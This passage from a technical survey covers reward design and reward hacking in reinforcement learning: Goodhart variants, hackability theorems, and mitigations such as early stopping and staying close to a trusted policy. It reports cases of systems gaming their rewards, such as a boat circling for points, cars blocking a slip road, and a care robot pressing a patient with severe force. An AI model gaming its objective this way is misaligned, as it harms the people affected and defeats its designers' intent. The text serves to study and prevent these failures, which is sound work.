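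Thirty experts were then each asked to design a reward and choose an algorithm for the game. Of the 22 whose work allowed the comparison, 15 had overfit their reward. More seriously, 53% of all the experts submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task in at least some layouts of the grid. Nearly everyone added to the obvious reward, 1 for each step without hunger, although it would have worked with any of the available algorithms.

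Most of the experts judged how good each situation was and forgot that rewards add up. One gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry only, −0.35 for being thirsty only and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reward is to drink forever and never eat, even though each number looks sensible. An agent that stays by the water and keeps drinking collects 0.3 at almost every step. If the food is nine steps away, an agent that heads for it has a 61% chance of becoming thirsty on the way. It then can't eat, and loses 1 per step until it gets back to the water.

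If even experts make such mistakes in a tiny game, it seems unwise for a system to take a written reward literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating the reward as evidence of what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind. Suppose someone writes a driving reward while thinking only of dry roads. They might have written the same reward whether they considered driving on ice harmless or terrible, so it provides no evidence about ice. Given this uncertainty, a cautious system would avoid ice where it can.

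### Scoring a reward against a person's ranking

The preference check gives a yes-or-no answer for one pair of drives. Muslimani and colleagues extend it to many pairs with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks a set of drives, or policies that mix several outcomes, and the coefficient measures how well the reward's ranking agrees:

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that are in the same order in the person's ranking and the reward's, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number that tie only in the person's ranking. The coefficient runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Unlike EPIC, it doesn't require a true reward to compare against.

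Suppose a person ranks four cars from best to worst: the car that always arrives, the parked car, the nine-in-ten car and the car that always crashes. These four make six pairs. The original reward agrees with the person on five pairs and reverses one, putting the nine-in-ten car above the parked car, so σ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. The following table shows what happens if the designer raises the crash penalty.

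| Crash penalty | Score of the nine-in-ten car | σ | Break-even crash risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 0.67 | 1 in 6 |
| 90 | 0 | 0.91 | 1 in 10 |
| 100 | −1 | 1 | 1 in 11 |
| 1,000 | −91 | 1 | 1 in 101 |

The last two rewards both get a perfect coefficient, although one allows about nine times as much risk as the other. To tell them apart, the person would also have to rank a car that crashes one time in 50. A perfect coefficient therefore shows agreement only on the drives in the sample. The coefficient also counts all mistakes equally. A reward that ranked a guaranteed crash above the nine-in-ten car, and got everything else right, would score 0.67 too.

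Muslimani and colleagues recommend choosing runs that show clearly different behaviour. In Hungry Thirsty, coefficients based on 12 well-chosen runs correlated highly with those based on 1,200. To test whether the coefficient helps people choose between rewards, they showed 11 practitioners a ranking of 12 runs and had them repeatedly choose one of two rewards. The practitioners chose the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time with only the formulas, 93% with the coefficient, and 95% with an added chart of the two rankings. They also found the task less demanding with this help. The ranking came from the game's own measure of success rather than from a human expert, so the study shows that a reliable ranking is useful, but not how reliable an expert's ranking would be.

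In a follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 practitioners the harder task of setting eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft has to touch down between two flags. This time the comparisons between pairs of landings came from a person, one of the authors. All the participants could see the return of each landing under their current weights, but only six could also see the coefficient. Systems trained on those six people's rewards landed on the target 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the other five.

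The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were very small. The standard error for the group of five was also 20 percentage points, which is possible only if one person's reward led to a successful landing nearly every time and the other four people's rewards hardly ever did. If one more person's reward had worked, the group's average would have doubled. Even with the coefficient, participants changed their weights 44 times on average, so the researchers also developed a smooth version of it that a computer can use to learn a reward directly from people's comparisons.

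### From objectives to weights

Participants in both studies received ready-made reward components. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) goes from a plain description of the task to a weighted sum in three steps.

The designer first lists objectives and asks why each one matters. Avoiding traffic and avoiding roadworks both matter because they save time, so the underlying objective is to minimise travel time. The designer then chooses a way to measure each underlying objective, such as the length of the trip in seconds. This step can be difficult. For collisions, Shi and Knox suggest peak acceleration or jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes), but a car that brakes hard to avoid a child would record high values without hitting anyone.

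In the second step, the designer draws a graph of what causes what and uses it to remove redundant measurements. A variable counts as covered if the designer measures it or if all its direct causes are covered. Suppose passengers' discomfort depends only on jerk and cabin noise. If a survey costs 10 and each sensor costs 2, the designer can cover discomfort for 4 by measuring its causes. An efficient algorithm finds the cheapest set of measurements that covers everything the designer cares about. But the result depends on the graph being complete. Knox and colleagues describe passengers who become frightened when a driver brakes later than they would themselves, even though the driver has seen the danger. A survey might pick up that fear, but sensors for jerk and noise would miss it.

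In the third step, a person chooses between pairs of imaginary trips, and their choices are used to find the weights. For example, someone who would spend ten extra minutes to save $5 values a minute at no more than 50 cents. The next question might be whether they would spend the same ten minutes to save $2.50. If a minute is worth between nothing and $1 to them, each answer halves the remaining range, and ten answers narrow it to about a tenth of a cent. With more weights, each answer rules out a large part of the possible combinations.

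Each question concerns only trade-offs that earlier answers left open, so the answers can never contradict one another. Shi and Knox present this as an advantage, but it also lets mistakes go unnoticed. Suppose someone who values a minute at 60 cents accidentally answers yes to the first question. The procedure then rules out 60 cents, and no later question checks it again. Repeating a few questions would help catch such errors. Shi and Knox prove how efficient the procedure is but haven't yet tested it with people.

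### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now do much of the trial and error. They write a reward as code, train systems on it, read the results and revise the code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) introduces BIRD, a benchmark that compares such methods on simulated robots. Most of the methods it tested had a language model write eight rewards in each of five rounds and kept those that led to the best results.

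The designers of the simulations had supplied their own scores for each task. To check these against human judgement, two people watched 257 clips of trained robots and rated how fully each robot had completed its task. For most clips, they also rated how natural the behaviour looked. The table shows the rank correlation between their completion ratings and the designers' scores, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

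| Simulated tasks | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-World: a robot arm opens drawers, presses buttons and so on | 0.78 | 0.60 to 0.89 |
| Gym MuJoCo: simple bodies move and balance | 0.57 | 0.38 to 0.72 |
| Assistax: a robot helps a patient | 0.36 | 0.00 to 0.76 |
| HumanoidBench: a humanoid robot walks or crawls | 0.26 | 0.04 to 0.47 |

The last two correlations are low for opposite reasons, so a low correlation alone can't show which measure is wrong. In Assistax, raters gave higher marks than the benchmark because the robot's arm seemed to be in the right place, but the video often didn't show whether the tool was touching the patient, so the benchmark's score was based on better information. In HumanoidBench, raters gave much lower marks than the benchmark because robots could score well without recognisably walking or crawling.

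The HumanoidBench reward combines posture, speed and low effort. Of the 67 trained policies that people rated, nine earned more than 75% of the reward needed to count as a success, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Training can find bizarre solutions, so the researchers also wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned comparable rewards, which shows that the reward itself was at fault.

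In the most alarming case, a care robot learned to scratch a patient's itch and scored well on the reward supplied with the task. But at one point it pressed on the simulated patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms, which would cause severe pain. The policy did poorly on a separate Assistax score meant to reflect human preferences.

Both raters were authors of the study. They didn't know which method had produced each clip, but they knew what the study was about. Their ratings agreed well on completion, with a correlation of 0.83, but less well on naturalness, with a correlation of 0.54. Two people can't establish what the public would consider a natural way to open a drawer. But the main finding doesn't depend on fine distinctions, since hardly anyone would describe hopping backwards as walking.

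A language model that judges images could rate far more clips, but it has similar weaknesses. In BIRD, the model's ratings of poor and middling policies were about as close to the benchmark scores as people's were, but for high-scoring policies its average error was almost twice as large. The ratings therefore guide a search less reliably as the robots improve.

These results also bear on Russell and Norvig's advice to measure what one wants and not how the system should achieve it. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), however, concludes from reward hacking that designers need to be specific about how the desired outcome should come about. The two positions are closer than they seem, because a patient's pain is a result of how the robot scratches, so measuring it is still measuring an outcome. The designer had left out an outcome that matters to the patient. Rewarding one particular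 arm movement would be riskier, because a gentler movement might exist.

### When stakeholders disagree

All these checks need a human judgement as the standard. It hardly matters whose judgement is used to compare a crash with a car that stays parked, but it may matter a great deal for the nine-in-ten car. Suppose a passenger with a medical emergency would rather take that car than stay at home, while a resident on the route would rather it stayed parked, and they agree on everything else. A reward function with a crash penalty of 50 has a coefficient of 1 for the passenger and 0.67 for the resident, and a penalty of 100 reverses these figures. Both reward functions average 0.83, so the coefficient can't settle the dispute.

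One could give the resident's ranking more weight because the resident gains nothing from the trip, or the passenger's because the passenger's need is urgent. Those are moral arguments, and collecting more rankings won't resolve them. Jacobs and Wallach make a similar point about fairness, which people understand in different and sometimes conflicting ways. A debate about which formula to use is often a debate about values, and they argue that people should openly treat it as one. Otherwise the mathematics makes it harder for those most affected to take part.

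Consulting those people early can change what a designer measures. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025) warns that members of affected groups may feel excluded if researchers ask for their views only after defining the concept they want to measure. In the driving example, residents who could only choose between crash penalties might never get to say they also care about noise. Knox and colleagues list many others with an interest in how a car drives, including cyclists, regulators, manufacturers and taxi companies. They suggest that different regions may need different rewards, or one reward that takes the region into account. But they found no established method for measuring how well a reward serves a set of stakeholders.

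A designer can at least report the results for each group separately, because an average of 0.83 could mean that everyone mostly agrees with the reward, or that it suits one group perfectly and another badly. A designer can also record how the reward came about. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* proposes documents called Reward Reports for this. For a taxi, such a report could state who ranked the drives, which groups weren't consulted, what the reward leaves out and why the penalty for a crash is 50 and not 100. Even basic documentation would be an improvement, since only one of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely fully described its reward, its discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end a drive. Without those details, an outsider can't calculate how much risk the reward allows.

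## Why a reward can stop tracking performance once it is optimised

People can check a reward only on behaviour they have seen or imagined. The fourth premise of the case for a single function requires the reward to also correctly rank the new behaviour that training then produces.

A famous early example comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which people normally try to finish the course quickly. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, and in 2016 OpenAI trained a system to play it using these points as the reward. Human players pick up points while racing, so among them a high score is a reasonable sign of a good race. But the system found a lagoon where its boat could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and never finished the race, but its score was about 20% higher than the human average.

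### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, writing that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version, which *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) credits to Strathern, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms that can produce this effect.

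Regressional Goodhart comes from noise, so it affects any inexact measure. If a score is true quality plus an error, picking the highest score also tends to pick a lucky error. Suppose the true quality of a group of cars and the errors in a road test both follow normal distributions with the same spread. If the top car scores 4 points above average, its expected quality is only 2 points above average. The tester should still pick it, because no other car has a higher expected quality, but should expect it to do worse than its score.

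In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes a system outside the range in which the reward was observed to track performance. Suppose engineers test distances of 10 to 40 metres and find that passengers feel safer the further their taxi keeps from the car in front. A taxi trained to increase the distance might drop back until it blocks the road behind it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to the difference between interpolating and extrapolating, and considers it harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because behaviour changes sharply.

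Causal Goodhart occurs when a measure is correlated with a goal, but the system raises the measure in a way that bypasses the reason for the correlation. In an example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), longer answers are better on average because informative answers tend to be long. A reward model may therefore learn to favour length, and training against it gives longer answers that are no better, because padding adds no information. Picking the longer of two answers could still help if people wrote them without aiming for length.

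Adversarial Goodhart requires another person or agent whose aims differ from those of whoever sets the reward. For example, French colonial officials in Hanoi paid a bounty for rats' tails, assuming that each tail meant a dead rat, but rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

The damage from optimisation depends partly on how large the errors in the reward can get. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak version of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong version, in which it is harmful. It proves that which version applies depends on how common very large errors are (the tail of the error distribution).

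Even a rare scoring fault can matter when a developer selects for the highest score. Suppose one car design in 1,000 triggers a bug in the scoring software that adds 100 points, which is far more than real differences in quality would add. If the developer picks the highest-scoring of 100 designs, there is a 90% chance that none of them triggers the bug. With 10,000 designs, about ten will trigger it, and the winner will almost certainly be one of those. It will be only about as good as the best of ten ordinary designs, so testing the extra 9,900 has made the result worse. If the designs that trigger the bug are also less safe, the winner could be worse than a design picked at random.

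### Omitted attributes and the ten-hour trade-off

A measure can also fail without noise, bugs or cheating. Suppose a team has ten hours to divide between a car's speed (a hours) and its safety (b hours). The car's true value is √a + √b, so each extra hour on either quality adds less than the one before. The team's proxy is √a, which leaves out safety.

| Hours on speed | Hours on safety | Proxy | True value |
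|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

The proxy and the true value rise together for the first five hours moved to speed, so a team that had tried only those designs would find that the proxy ranked them perfectly. After that, each hour moved to speed lowers the true value. The tenth hour, for example, adds 0.16 for speed but takes away 1 for safety.

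*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, the reward includes only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs. If the system settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the reward ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the reward includes.

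In their example, the designer of a content feed cares about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100, so setting each level to 5 gives a total of 20. If the reward covers only revenue and engagement, and no level can fall below 0, optimising it raises those two to about 7.1 each and drops the other two to 0. The total falls to 14.1. By symmetry, the same happens with any other pair.

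Here the loss stops at 14.1 because no attribute can go below 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the loss can be as large as you like if the omitted attributes have low enough minimums and no attribute can grow or shrink without limit while overall utility stays above a fixed level. The second condition fails if, for example, a car's value is a + b and the two must add up to at most 10, because a car with a = 1,000 and b = −990 is then worth as much as one with a = b = 5. The condition holds if each further loss of safety hurts more and each further gain in speed helps less, which seems closer to how people value cars. Omissions are also common in practice. Knox and colleagues closely examined ten driving rewards, and all ten left out something that matters.

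Economists had studied the same trade-off in employment. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled a worker who divides attention between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Paying more for a measurable task draws effort away from the others. If the neglected tasks matter enough, the employer may do best to pay a fixed wage. In one of their examples, a bonus for pupils' test results may lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't cover.

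In the ten-hour example, a worker on a fixed wage who has no reason to favour speed might split the time equally and produce 4.47. A worker with a large enough bonus for speed would produce 3.16. But the fixed wage works only because people will do some useful work without a bonus for it. A network that starts from random settings does no useful work by default, and removing its reward would leave it with nothing to learn from. The comparison with workers fits better when a system starts from a policy that already behaves reasonably.

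### When a proxy is safe under any amount of optimisation

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, looked for proxies that would be safe whatever path training took. Let J₁ be the expected return under the true reward and J₂ the expected return under the proxy. For a given environment and set of policies, the two rewards are hackable if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

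J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if moving from some policy π′ to another policy π would raise the proxy return and lower the true return. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable. A pair that ties under one reward and differs under the other doesn't count.

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that gives a reward of 1 for the attic and 0 for the other rooms is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom with 1 each is unhackable, as long as the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. Leaving out the kitchen can create or remove ties between the robot's options, but it can't reverse a preference.

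If the robot may act at random, the two-room proxy becomes hackable too. One policy cleans only the attic and scores 1 under both rewards. Another always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the attic one day in ten, so its true score is 1.1 and its proxy score is 0.1. Switching from the second policy to the first raises the proxy score but lowers the true score.

Skalse and colleagues prove that almost every proxy has this problem. Suppose the set of policies contains an open set, roughly a policy together with all sufficiently small changes to its action probabilities. Then two rewards are unhackable only if one gives every policy in the set the same score or both rank the policies in the same order.

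Rewards that rank policies in the same order as the true reward are an exception. Doubling the true reward, or adding potential-based shaping when the distribution of starting states is fixed, produces a different function that is safe to optimise. Later papers often misstate the theorem, perhaps because the original abstract mentions only the constant case. For example, *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) states that an unhackable proxy has to be a multiple of the true reward, which would wrongly exclude shaping.

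The proof uses the fact that J is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. If we treat those frequencies as coordinates, each policy is a point and each reward is a direction in which J rises. When two rewards rank policies differently, their directions differ, so some small step raises J for one reward and lowers it for the other. In an open set, this step can always be made small enough to stay inside the set. Considering only policies that score close to the best on the proxy doesn't help, because they also contain an open set.

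For a finite set of policies, by contrast, Skalse and colleagues prove that every true reward has at least one unhackable proxy that isn't constant and ranks the policies differently from the true reward. In a finite environment, the policies that never act at random form a finite set, which is why the two-room proxy could work. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in the theorem by adding the condition that the points representing the policies don't all lie on one line. Three robots that clean the attic on 0%, 50% and 100% of days, and do nothing else, break this condition. A reward can rank them only in that order, in reverse order or all equal, so a proxy can't partially match the true ranking. The theorem also guarantees only that some unhackable proxy exists, and a designer may well have written a different one.

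Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, because it counts a proxy as hackable even if the only reversals involve behaviour that training would never find. For example, a dishwashing robot whose reward ignores climate change is hackable, because solving climate change without washing dishes would score badly, but nobody expects the robot to discover how to solve it. A hackable reward can therefore still train a useful system, but a higher J always means a better system only if the proxy ranks policies in exactly the right order. Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards to produce a policy in a controlled setting and validating it before deployment.

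Even such a proxy isn't enough if a system trains in a simulator that behaves differently from the real world. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a similar theorem for this case. On large sets of policies, two simulators with the same reward will rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. Restricting training to a finite set of policies doesn't guarantee a safe alternative for simulators either.

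### Why performance rises before it falls

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the same geometry to explain why training on a flawed proxy often helps at first. In a finite environment, the achievable frequencies form a polytope, a shape with flat faces. Training starts with a policy whose frequencies lie inside the polytope, moves them in the direction of the proxy until they reach a face, and then moves them along the surface.

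Suppose a robot can spend up to nine hours vacuuming and mopping. The proxy reward gives 2 points for an hour of vacuuming and 1 for an hour of mopping, but the owner values them the other way round.

| Stage | Vacuuming | Mopping | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 hours | 1 hour | 5 | 4 |
| All nine hours in use | 6 hours | 3 hours | 15 | 12 |
| End of training | 9 hours | 0 hours | 18 | 9 |

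At first, the robot raises the proxy fastest by adding two hours of vacuuming for each hour of mopping, and the owner benefits from both. Once all nine hours are used, the robot can raise the proxy only by replacing mopping with vacuuming. Each hour it swaps adds 1 to the proxy and subtracts 1 from the true value.

The angle between the two rewards here is about 37°. Karwowski and colleagues measure it after removing differences that don't affect the ranking, which makes the angle a STARC distance. If the angle is below 90° and training starts inside the polytope, the first stretch of training always raises the true return. Every later change of direction risks lowering it, and the risk is greater when the angle is large.

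To see how often this happens, they generated small environments, including grids, cliffs and random networks of states, with pairs of random rewards at various distances from each other. They then optimised one reward in each pair with increasing intensity and treated the other as the true reward. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. That figure depends on how they drew the rewards, so it isn't an estimate of how often a designer's proxy will fail. But it does show that the pattern can occur in ordinary environments, even when nobody has chosen the rewards to produce it.

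### Proxies that fail in realistic simulations

In 2022 Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed proxy rewards that a designer might plausibly write, using simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood-sugar control, and the Atari game Riverraid. Each proxy gave an attribute the wrong weight, measured the wrong quantity or covered too small an area. The researchers varied the systems' abilities, for example by using larger networks or training for longer. Optimising the proxy led to reward hacking in five of the nine settings. More capable systems often scored higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward, and in some cases the true reward dropped abruptly.

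In the traffic simulation, a few automated cars drive among human drivers. The true goal is to shorten everyone's journey time, and the proxy is average speed. Some of the systems learned to block the slip road so that cars already on the motorway could drive freely. Average speed rose even though the drivers on the slip road were stuck.

Average speed is a reasonable choice, because in ordinary traffic higher speeds go with shorter journeys. Laidlaw and colleagues base their definition of reward hacking on this kind of correlation. They start with a trusted policy, such as a model of normal human driving, and call a reward a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the steps that this policy takes. Reward hacking occurs when a system optimised on the proxy earns a lower true return than the trusted policy.

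This definition is less strict than the one Skalse and colleagues use. It allows a proxy to be badly wrong about situations that the trusted policy rarely meets, and it doesn't count a system as hacking just because it falls short of the best possible result. It also excludes the negative of the true reward, since training on that would make things worse but nobody would call it a proxy. The drawback is that whether a system counts as hacking depends on which policy the designer trusts. If human drivers are worse in one city than in another, the same automated cars could count as hacking in one and not in the other.

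### Outcomes, capability and catastrophe

Most published cases of reward hacking have done little harm, and designers could usually fix the reward afterwards. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that this will change if systems become capable enough. Their argument applies to rewards that depend only on outcomes, which they call consequentialist, and not to training a system to imitate people's actions.

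Marklund and colleagues compare a policy and a reward that are each chosen without any information about the world or people's wishes. The policy is useless but fairly safe. For instance, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network will fall over and lie there. The reward is far more dangerous if a superintelligent robot maximises it, because the robot would rearrange the world into whatever state the reward happens to favour. Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the values of these two cases. They give conditions under which a sufficiently capable system will perform catastrophically unless its proxy reward contains an impractically large amount of information about the true reward.

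A rough example shows why a reward might need to contain so much information. Suppose a good world has to meet 1,000 separate conditions, nearly all of which hold today, and a designer describes 100 of them in a reward. A weak system changes little, so most of the other 900 continue to hold. A system that can rebuild everything to get the highest possible score has no reason to preserve them. If each independently had an even chance of still holding afterwards, the chance that all 900 did would be one in 2⁹⁰⁰.

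The result depends on strong assumptions: the reward stays fixed, and the system knows its environment and finds the policy that is exactly best for the proxy. The proxy also depends on the environment only through the true reward, so the designer can't adapt it to the environment. In practice, developers watch what a system does and revise its reward. Real systems also don't find exact optima, and it may often be easier to get a high score without rebuilding everything. The theorem is a good reason not to give an extremely capable system a fixed reward and leave it alone, but it is much less relevant to a system that people can still correct.

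Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting capability by the right amount can avoid catastrophe and still produce valuable results. In the ten-hour example, likewise, a system that starts with two hours on speed and can move only three more hours there reaches the best design, worth 4.47. If it can move all eight, it reaches the worst design in the table.

### Stopping early

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the true return falls. Nobody can observe the true return directly, so Karwowski and colleagues use a bound θ on the angle between the true reward and the proxy. Training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below

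sin(θ) × ‖R‖

where ‖R‖ is the length of the proxy reward as a vector. For the cleaning robot, the length is √5, or about 2.24. The gain is 2.24 until all nine hours are in use and then falls to 0.71. If the designer knows that the angle is at most 37°, the threshold is 1.34, so the robot stops at six hours of vacuuming and three of mopping, where the true value is 12.

This rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It loses reward because it stops as soon as any reward within the angle could start to fall. Suppose the owner actually values only vacuuming, at 1 point an hour. That reward is 27° from the proxy, so the rule would still stop the robot at 6 points, when continuing would have given 9.

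The guarantee also depends on the bound being correct. A designer who wrongly believes that the angle is at most 10° would set a threshold of 0.39, and the robot would carry on until it did no mopping at all. Experts can help estimate the angle by judging a sample of behaviour, but the sample may again miss cases where the proxy is wrong.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Another remedy lets training continue but penalises a system for moving away from a trusted policy. Laidlaw and colleagues measure the distance with χ² (chi-squared), which compares how often the two policies take each action in each state. Suppose the trusted policy is human driving, and human drivers spend 1% of their time waiting on slip roads. A system that differs only in spending 10% of its time there has a χ² of 0.8, while one that spends 50% has a χ² of 24.

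They prove a lower bound on how much the true return improves:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²))

The proxy gain and the true gain are both measured relative to the trusted policy, in standard deviations of its rewards. If the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1, the true gain is at least 0.19 when χ² is 2. When χ² is 5, the lower bound is −0.43, so the system may have become worse. There is no guarantee if the system does anything that the trusted policy never does.

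Developers of language models already use a similar penalty, but they usually apply it to action probabilities, which can miss slow changes. For example, a system that gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin each time differs little from a trusted policy at any single step, but the patient's blood sugar may drift far outside the healthy range. The table shows the true return in four simulations, where higher is better and the units differ between rows.

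| Simulation | Trusted policy | Proxy only | Penalty on action probabilities | Penalty on visit frequencies | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood sugar (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

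Training on the proxy alone produced a worse policy than the trusted one every time. The penalty on visit frequencies prevented this and did better than the penalty on action probabilities. In the traffic and blood-sugar simulations, it recovered most of what training on the true reward could have achieved. It recovered little in the pandemic simulation, probably because the best policy there is very different from the trusted one, and the penalty keeps the system close to the trusted policy.

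These results are also favourable because they use whichever penalty strength gave the highest true return. A designer without access to the true reward couldn't choose the strength that way. The formula for the bound does suggest a strength, but it requires an estimate of r.

How far a system moves from its starting policy isn't always a good guide to danger either. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a proxy that overstates every score by the same amount still ranks outputs perfectly, so a system can move any distance without harm. Conversely, a small change can be enough to exploit an error near the starting policy. If a trusted driver occasionally triggers a faulty sensor that adds a large bonus to the reward, a system that starts from the driver's behaviour may need to change very little to trigger it more often.

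### Planning for several possible rewards

A designer who doubts the proxy can list other rewards that might be the true one, and train a system to do well under the worst of them. Suppose one of the cleaning robot's two tasks is worth 2 points an hour and the other 1, but the designer doesn't know which. Nine hours of vacuuming would earn either 18 or 9. Dividing the time equally would earn 13.5 in both cases, which is more than the worst case of 9 and the 12 from stopping early.

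Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, apply this idea to every reward that has a given correlation with the proxy under a trusted policy. They found a formula for the worst such reward, so the system doesn't have to search through them. With the correlation and units used above, the guaranteed true gain is

r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

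For a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a χ² of 2, this gives 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.20, slightly more than the 0.19 from the earlier bound. The two methods are closely related, since planning for the worst reward is another way of penalising distance from the trusted policy.

In simulations, this method had better worst-case returns than the penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues propose, partly because it optimises the worst case. More usefully, its average results were higher and less variable over a wide range of correlations. Liu and colleagues also developed a version for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. It shows the weights of the worst reward, so a designer can see which mistake would do the most damage. But no version helps if the true reward isn't in the set. For example, a robot that plans only for uncertainty about vacuuming and mopping can still wake the household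 at night.

Disagreement can also indicate where a reward is unreliable. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reduces the weight of a reward when several value estimates differ or human raters disagree. The method cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in simulations, where the raters were also simulated. It assumes that large errors come with large disagreement, so it can miss a fault that every rater overlooks.

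Inverse reward design, proposed by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, treats the written reward (the proxy) as evidence of what its designer wants. To judge how plausible each alternative is, the system estimates how likely the designer would have been to write the proxy if that alternative were the true reward. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the situations they have in mind.

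The same written reward can justify different behaviour depending on where the designer tested it. Suppose a cleaning robot's reward doesn't mention vases, and breaking one is equally likely to do 0 or 100 units of harm. If the designer tested the robot only in an empty house, the omission is no evidence about whether vases matter, so the expected harm stays at 50 and the robot should go round them. But suppose the test house was full of vases, and a designer would leave them out of the reward 90% of the time if they didn't matter and only 10% of the time if they did. The probability that they matter then falls to 10% and the expected harm to 10, so the robot has less reason to avoid them.

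This approach addresses the cause of many failures more directly than stopping early, because it doesn't assume that whatever the reward leaves out is acceptable. However, it needs a realistic model of how designers make mistakes, and the experts who designed rewards for Hungry Thirsty made some surprising mistakes. The system also has to recognise that a vase might matter, but if it treats too many things as possibly important, it may do almost nothing.

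Asking the designer again can reduce that uncertainty. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person who regularly updates an incomplete reward can keep benefiting from a system that would eventually cause harm if the reward stayed fixed. In the ten-hour example, the team could reward speed for the first five hours of work on the car, look at the result and then start rewarding safety. The team would need to notice in time that safety had become more urgent, which is harder when a system changes quickly or the damage takes years to appear.

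## Rewards for language models and how well they measure quality

Designers can start a driving reward from distances and collisions, but they have nothing so easy to count when someone asks a language model for comfort after a bad presentation. Yu and colleagues point out that designers often have only a description of what they want and must turn it into numbers. For language models, they mainly do this by fitting a model to people's choices between answers, running an automatic check, or having another model mark the answer against a list of criteria.

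The policy here is the language model. Developers usually treat a whole answer as one action with one reward, so the return equals that reward. The third premise then requires the reward to rank answers as people would.

### Rewards learned from comparisons

A reward model is a trained model that predicts how people would judge an answer. To build one, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask people which they prefer. They then take a language model, make it output a single number r instead of text, and adjust it until the preferred answers tend to get the higher numbers. The usual formula for this comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

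P(people choose A over B) = e^{r(A)} / (e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)})

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the predicted probability that a person chooses A is e² / (e² + e¹), which is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73. Each recorded choice adds a penalty of −log P, where P is the predicted probability of that choice, and training minimises the average penalty. Here the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. If 73 people out of 100 choose A, the average penalty is lowest when the gap between the two scores is about 1.

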